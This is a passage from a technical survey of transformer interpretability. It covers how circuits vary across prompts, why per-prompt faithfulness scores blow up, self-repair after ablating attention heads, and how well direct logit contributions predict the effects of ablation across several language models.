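The control makes this strong evidence that different circuits can perform the same function, though it doesn't completely rule out small differences between bands. In all five models, the extra edges improved accuracy slightly more on their own condition, by 0.016 to 0.029. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models' accuracy almost to chance, which left little room to detect it.

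Each circuit keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so the test could also miss differences in the positions at which the model uses an edge. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the positions separately, the differences between bands were only slightly larger than those within them.

These results don't contradict the seven pairs that Rai and colleagues found. Changing word frequency doesn't change the prompt's layout, while most of their variants changed the layout, the number of items or the item the prompt asks about. They also used a transfer test, which is more informative than measuring overlap.

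In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) provide further evidence that layout matters. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This division is much sharper than the one between frequency bands, but it is still mainly evidence about structure. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That would follow only if new templates keep requiring new computation, which overlap alone can't establish.

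How much circuits vary across prompts also depends on the unit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took the top-scoring 10% of units on each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured what share of them were selected on at least half the prompts. Across six tasks and five models, the median share was 88.6% when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% when they were single neurons. The same model can therefore seem to use almost the same parts on every prompt or almost entirely different ones.

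Removing the common set of heads and MLP blocks for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did, so the high figure for these components isn't evidence of a shared mechanism for the task. On most tasks, removing the few recurring neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing random neurons, so those few are important even though the figure for neurons is low.

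### Why scores for single prompts vary so much

A circuit that is faithful on average can be very unfaithful on particular prompts. Faithfulness still varied enormously when Wu and colleagues gave every prompt its own circuit, which no other prompt could influence. The main cause therefore isn't that averaging produces a compromise that suits some prompts better than others.

They measure how far a circuit is from being faithful by

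$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\,\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the output between a contrasting prompt and the original one. A perfect circuit scores 0. Most prompts in one template had low scores, but one reached about 20.

The main reason is that the denominator, the model's own change, can be close to zero, which is also why shares of a logit can exceed 100%. An error of 0.02 in the circuit's output gives a score of 0.04 if the model's own change is 0.5, but 20 if it is 0.001. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst scores usually came from prompts where the model's own change was close to zero, even though the error before division tended to be smaller on those prompts.

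Prompt-by-prompt maps of faithfulness, like those that Rai and colleagues use to compare clusters, divide by a similar quantity, so a prompt on which every circuit scores badly may be one where the model barely responds to the change in the prompt. Showing the undivided error alongside the ratio would help to distinguish this case from a missing mechanism.

### Testing a proposed condition on new prompts

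If we choose groups after seeing the contributions, the groups will look different even if nothing distinguishes them. Component E from the previous section contributed normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If we separate its positive contributions from its negative ones, the two groups average about +0.4 and −0.4, and the split accounts for about 64% of the variance ($2/\pi$). Clustering on the contributions of thousands of components has the same problem, although the circularity is less obvious.

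Finding a description that fits the groups doesn't solve this. Suppose we check 1,000 yes-or-no features of the text on 100 prompts, and each feature is true of half the prompts and unrelated to E. The best feature will typically appear to explain about a tenth of E's variance, with a gap of about 0.34 between the group averages. Someone who reported only that feature would seem to have found a condition.

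The remedy is to state the condition in terms of the text, predict the sign or size of the contribution in each group, and check the prediction on prompts that weren't used to choose the condition. On 100 new prompts, the expected gap for E is zero, with a standard error of 0.1. Clusters alone aren't enough to make such a prediction, because Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to one. Someone first has to work out what the prompts in a cluster have in common.

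A real gap on new prompts could still be due to something that merely accompanies the condition, as Sudoku columns that already contain a 7 also tend to be fuller. Changing only the proposed feature is a stronger test. In the sudoku model, the researchers identified directions in the residual stream that record whether a digit is present in a row, column or box. On 300 boards where the model was about to place a digit, they changed only the values along those directions to match the board after the placement. The logit of the placement fell by as much as 25 on average, depending on the layer, and the model's top choice changed in about 99% of cases. This confirms that the model uses information about which digits are present, but it doesn't show how much of the effect passes through any one head.

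The order of these steps matters if an analysis also discards parts of the model whose average effect has no reliable sign, as the filter that Nikankin and colleagues tested does. Such a filter would keep a sudoku head with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ as a supporter on puzzles with few clues and as an opponent on puzzles with many. If a third of the puzzles contained the digit, the filter would discard the head, even though its contribution was predictable on every puzzle. Applying the filter separately to puzzles with and without the digit would keep the head in both groups, but the analysis would have to find that condition before discarding anything.

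## Whether a large direct contribution means the component matters

Even when we know which prompts a head contributes to, we don't know whether the model's performance depends on that head. The usual test is ablation, and its results can disagree with direct contributions. Removing a component may hurt performance only slightly even if its direct contribution is large, or a lot even if it has none.

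### The name movers and their backups

The best-known disagreement comes from the Mary and John task. The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small make larger direct contributions to the logit of "Mary" than any other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced each of the three heads' outputs with its average over sentences that mention three unrelated names, so the outputs no longer depended on who was in the sentence. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56.

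They then remeasured direct effects in the altered model and found that other heads now wrote the name. They called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy "John".

Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues saw later layers compensate for ablated ones in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda offer a different account, which they call speculative. The backup heads copy names on other kinds of text, and they also copy names here when given the residual stream that the name movers read. On this account, a signal that the sentence needs a name stays in the stream until some head responds to it.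 The backups are later heads that could respond but usually don't, because the name movers already have.

### Where self-repair comes from

Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in a logit and the change that a component's own contribution predicts. Write $\Delta z$ for the change in the logit after an ablation and $\Delta d$ for the change in the ablated component's direct contribution. Then

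$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta d$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda measured this for individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's contribution had been largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in several model families. It has three sources, because later heads ($h$) and later MLPs ($m$) change their contributions and the final normalization changes its scale:

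$$\Delta z - \Delta d = \sum_h \Delta d_h + \sum_m \Delta d_m + \text{effect of the new scale}$$

Normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. This figure is rough, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge. For each token, they divided the effect of the new scale by the head's contribution and capped the result between 0% and 100%, then averaged across tokens. Capping can produce a positive average from noise alone. For example, values of −40% and +40% on two tokens average to zero, but to 20% after capping. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For the head above, 30% of the contribution is 0.15, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.09.

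Still, zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right token's logit, even where the head had been supporting that token. The attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel in this model, so only the normalization comes after such a head.

The MLP response is partly concentrated in a few neurons. Many of these neurons erase some of the head's output when the head is intact and erase less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

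The amount of self-repair also varies a lot between tokens. Sometimes it exceeds the head's original contribution, so the logit rises when the head is removed. For some heads with sizeable contributions, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relationship between the contribution on a token and the effect of removing the head there. Scaling every contribution by the same factor therefore wouldn't predict the effects of removal.

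### The same loss in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair across model sizes on the Mary and John task. They zeroed the heads that copy the right name, starting with the largest direct contributors, and split the self-repair into three parts. The first comes from suppressing heads, which lower the name's logit less when there is less to suppress. The second is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the third is normalization.

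In GPT-2 XL, removing the top ten heads led to 0.97 logits of self-repair. The suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this and the other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest a larger share, but rescaling changes the logit difference between two names less than it changes the logit of a confidently predicted token, which is usually much larger.

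To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues estimated what happens when the removed contributions add up to exactly 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by suppressing heads | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored in total | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in the logit difference | none (rises by 0.05) | about 0.38 |

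Removing the same total contribution leaves the logit difference unchanged in the 410-million-parameter model, but lowers it by about three quarters of that contribution in the 12-billion-parameter model. Much of this gap comes from the suppressing heads. They normally reduce the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smaller model and only 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model can recover more when they suppress less. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in another model family, OPT. These results cover one simple task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, so we can't assume that self-repair keeps shrinking in larger models.

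Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged rather than removed. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision. The heads' direct contributions fell by a total of 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Whether self-repair is a reaction to damage

Components that show "self-repair" may be following a rule that also applies in the intact model, although the name suggests that they react to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by removing a signal gradually. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. Every statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer, so they could set the activation of one of these neurons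 anywhere on a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement and 0 is halfway between.

At each setting, they measured how much various later components supported the verdict. If a component only switched on after losing the signal, its support would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, most of the components followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

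Lines fitted to each component's support at three settings predicted its support at two others, with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, which means they supported the verdict more as the core signal weakened.

Suppose a component has $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -1.5$. It opposes the verdict by 0.5 in the intact run and supports it by 1 when $\lambda = 0$. Another component, with $a = 2$ and $\gamma = -2$, contributes 0 in the intact run and 2 when $\lambda = 0$. Its contribution also changes linearly with $\lambda$, although it looks like a backup that switches on after an ablation. Its contribution in the intact run can't be used to predict how much it would add if the signal disappeared.

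Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and 13 of the 81 had no reliable slope. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalization. But they measure each component's support by comparing two runs with the same core setting, so most of the effect of a changed scale cancels out of their numbers. The 4.5% therefore doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate.

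### How well contributions predict removal costs

Oskin removed the top components from the 46,080-component model and compared the resulting fall in the target logit with the sum of the removed components' contributions. The fall was 42% of that sum for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64.

Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, but some of it may come from normalization, since the measurement uses only the target logit. On GPT-2, the same comparison gives a negative ratio because the target logit rose when Oskin removed components that supported it. The figure of roughly half therefore doesn't generalize to other models. Most of Oskin's other tests use the margin between the target logit and the closest competing logit.

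Contributions are better at ranking components. Oskin removed components one at a time and compared the damage from each removal with the share of the prediction attributed to that component.

| Credited share | Average cost of removal |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | about a third of a logit |
| 5% to 15% | about four fifths of a logit |
| Over 15% | more than 2 logits |

The correlation across components was 0.60. The averages rise steadily, so a component with a large share is a good candidate for closer study. But a straight line through the data explains only 36% of the variation in how much components matter, which isn't enough to predict how much any one component matters.

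Direct contributions can systematically understate how much early components matter relative to later ones. The later half of the model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the top 16 from the earlier half. This makes sense because early components have more layers after them to act through, and direct contributions leave out these indirect effects. Oskin didn't find this bias in every model trained by others.

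### Large contributions from irrelevant text

A head may contribute to the right answer while reading text that has nothing to do with the question. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested whether such heads matter. They hid a relevant fact in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asked a question worded differently from the fact, so the model had to understand the fact to answer.

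They split each head's contribution to the answer's logit by the token it came from. With $\phi_j$ for the contribution from position $j$, $n$ for the length of the fact and $N$ for the length of the whole text, a head's score is

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{fact}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{fact}} \phi_j$$

averaged over answer tokens and questions. The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to a passage as long as the fact.

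In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Gema and colleagues then ablated the heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions to the answer's logit were equally large. They interpreted these contributions as coming mainly from outside the fact. Ablating these heads left performance close to the result for random heads.

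This is good evidence against treating every large contribution as important, but irrelevant sources may not be the only explanation. A head also gets a strongly negative score if it reads the fact and lowers the answer's logit. For a 20-token fact in a 2,000-token text, the formula divides the contribution from the rest of the text by 99, so a contribution of −1 from the fact has the same effect on the score as a contribution of +99 from the rest. Some of the lowest-scoring heads may be suppressing the answer, and we wouldn't expect removing them to hurt performance.

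The type of ablation matters too. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average instead of deleting the head's output. A head that finds the fact by matching it to the question would lose that ability, but a head that gathers its contribution from all over the text might still write much of it.

Contributions were nevertheless useful for finding groups of heads that matter. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by attention instead of contribution, ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-8B left an overlap of 0.148. But in Gemma-3-27B the attention ranking did better, with an overlap of 0.118 after ablating 20 heads, against 0.369 for the contribution ranking. The contribution ranking was also poor at identifying which individual heads matter. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top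 ten when the researchers ranked heads by the effect of patching their activations.

### Heads with no direct contribution

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the study of wrongly written plus and minus signs, gives examples of both kinds of error from the same experiment. The models were computing matrix determinants or integrating by parts. The researchers zeroed each head's output at the position where the model writes the sign, then compared the resulting change in the written sign's lead with the head's direct contribution to that lead.

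| Model and task | Head | Direct contribution | Change in lead | Change in second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, determinants | 36.33 | +2.89 | −0.46 | +0.01 |
| Phi-4, integration | 36.33 | +3.99 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 60.5 | about 0 | −1.01 | −0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 60.4 | about 0 | +1.36 | +0.51 |

The head in Phi-4 has a larger direct contribution than any other head in the study and any MLP layer in the same model, but removing it barely changes the lead. The two heads in Gemma would rank at the bottom by direct contribution, but removing either one moves the lead by up to a logit or more, in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that these heads act through later MLPs. This is the natural explanation for an effect with no direct path, but they didn't hold the MLPs fixed to confirm it.

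For Gemma, the second test used new errors, and the effects shrank by more than half but kept the same direction. Removing all the heads that supported the written sign lowered its lead by 0.80 on the new errors, compared with 0.02 for a set of control heads. For Phi-4, the second test repeated the ablation on the original errors, so the two results should agree. Instead, the result changed from −0.46 to +0.01, which suggests that some detail of the procedure differed.

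The same study found that removing similar contributions can have very different effects in different models. On determinant errors, one late MLP layer in Llama-3.3-70B contributed 3.06 logits to the wrong sign's lead, and one in Gemma contributed 2.89. When the researchers removed the part of each layer's output that distinguishes plus from minus, the lead fell by 1.79 in Llama but only 0.52 in Gemma. They measured the contributions and the effects of removal on different sets of errors, so the comparison is approximate. In Phi-4, ablating the fifteen layers with the largest contributions lowered the lead by only 1.34, compared with a median lead of 17.8.

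### How the method of ablation changes the result

So far we have judged contributions against the result of ablating the component. But that result also depends on choices, including what replaces the component's output.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The halfway point is 2, so on the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, an activation of $v$ corresponds to $\lambda = v - 2$. If the neuron's average over a dataset is 1.5, mean ablation gives $\lambda = -0.5$. Zero ablation gives $\lambda = -2$, well below the false statement's value of −1. Setting this neuron to zero therefore gives later components a stronger "false" signal than the false statement does, rather than just removing the neuron's information about truth.

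The value that replaces an ablated component's output also affects normalization. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalization scale shrank on 100% of tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. The choice of replacement matters less for some components, such as those at the top of Oskin's list.

Ablation can also produce internal states that no text would cause. Performance may then fall because later components receive strange input, even if they didn't need the removed information. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore add a second test. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured its preference between two answer words, which shifted when the counts changed from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. They first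 zeroed a set of heads to see how much of the shift disappeared. Then they restored the heads and replaced their outputs with their averages from the opposite condition, to see how closely this reproduced the shift.

When the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift, and the swap reproduced 97% of it. When the Cs came first, removing 66% took zeroing twelve heads, and the swap reproduced 76%. Zeroing heads could remove the shift merely by disrupting the model, but disruption alone would be unlikely to reproduce it, because that requires a change in a particular direction.

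Li and colleagues use direct contributions to shortlist heads, without assuming that the contributions add up to the effect of an intervention. They prove that the sum of the contributions predicts both effects to within an error $\varepsilon$, which bounds everything the contributions leave out, including later responses and normalization. The size of $\varepsilon$ can't be determined from the contributions alone.

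Ablations can also go wrong because of a programming mistake. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found one in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each of the twelve heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and the model joins these into a list of 768, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Removing a head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the mixing. The code zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, which deleted part of every head's output and left most of the chosen head's output in place. On a simple copying task, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

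Measuring accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right, so an ablation may make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. On new examples, removing one of the top five heads lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

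These controls show that the five heads matter for copying, but not that they are specific to it. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by about 0.27 nats. Removing random sets of heads produced at least as large a difference between the two tasks about 8% of the time, and 27% in a larger rerun.

### What a low removal cost leaves open

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls head ablation the strongest available method for establishing causes in neural networks, arguing that a head must have been contributing if removing it degrades performance. This inference is reasonable if the experiment controls for disruption. But a head may still have contributed even if removing it leaves performance unchanged.

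Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough to produce it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that the outcome would be the same without one of them, even though all of them played a causal role. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) also discusses preemption, where one cause acts and another would have acted if the first had not, and gives backup heads as an example.

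The table compares these cases for two invented heads, A and B, in a model whose logit difference is 3.

| | A writes | B writes | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head supplies half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both write 3, and a later head removes the excess | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B writes only when A doesn't | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

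In the last two cases, removing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both shows that they do, just as removing the brake heads together had an effect that removing any one of them did not. The effects of removing each head alone and both together still don't distinguish the second case from the third. Only the direct contributions show that B was writing in one of these cases and not in the other.

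Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads for the Mary and John task, which have about 67 million subsets. They removed selected subsets from both the full model and a version containing only those 26 heads, to see whether the two still behaved alike. For some subsets, the two versions' logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference, so parts of the model outside the 26 heads can evidently produce much of the same effect.

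They also checked that each of the 26 heads was needed by looking for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. They found such a set in every case, although removing some heads then changed the logit difference by as little as 1% of its original value. This test can uncover a head whose importance is hidden by redundancy. But it would also count head B in the last row as needed, even though B wrote nothing in the intact run, because removing A first makes B essential.
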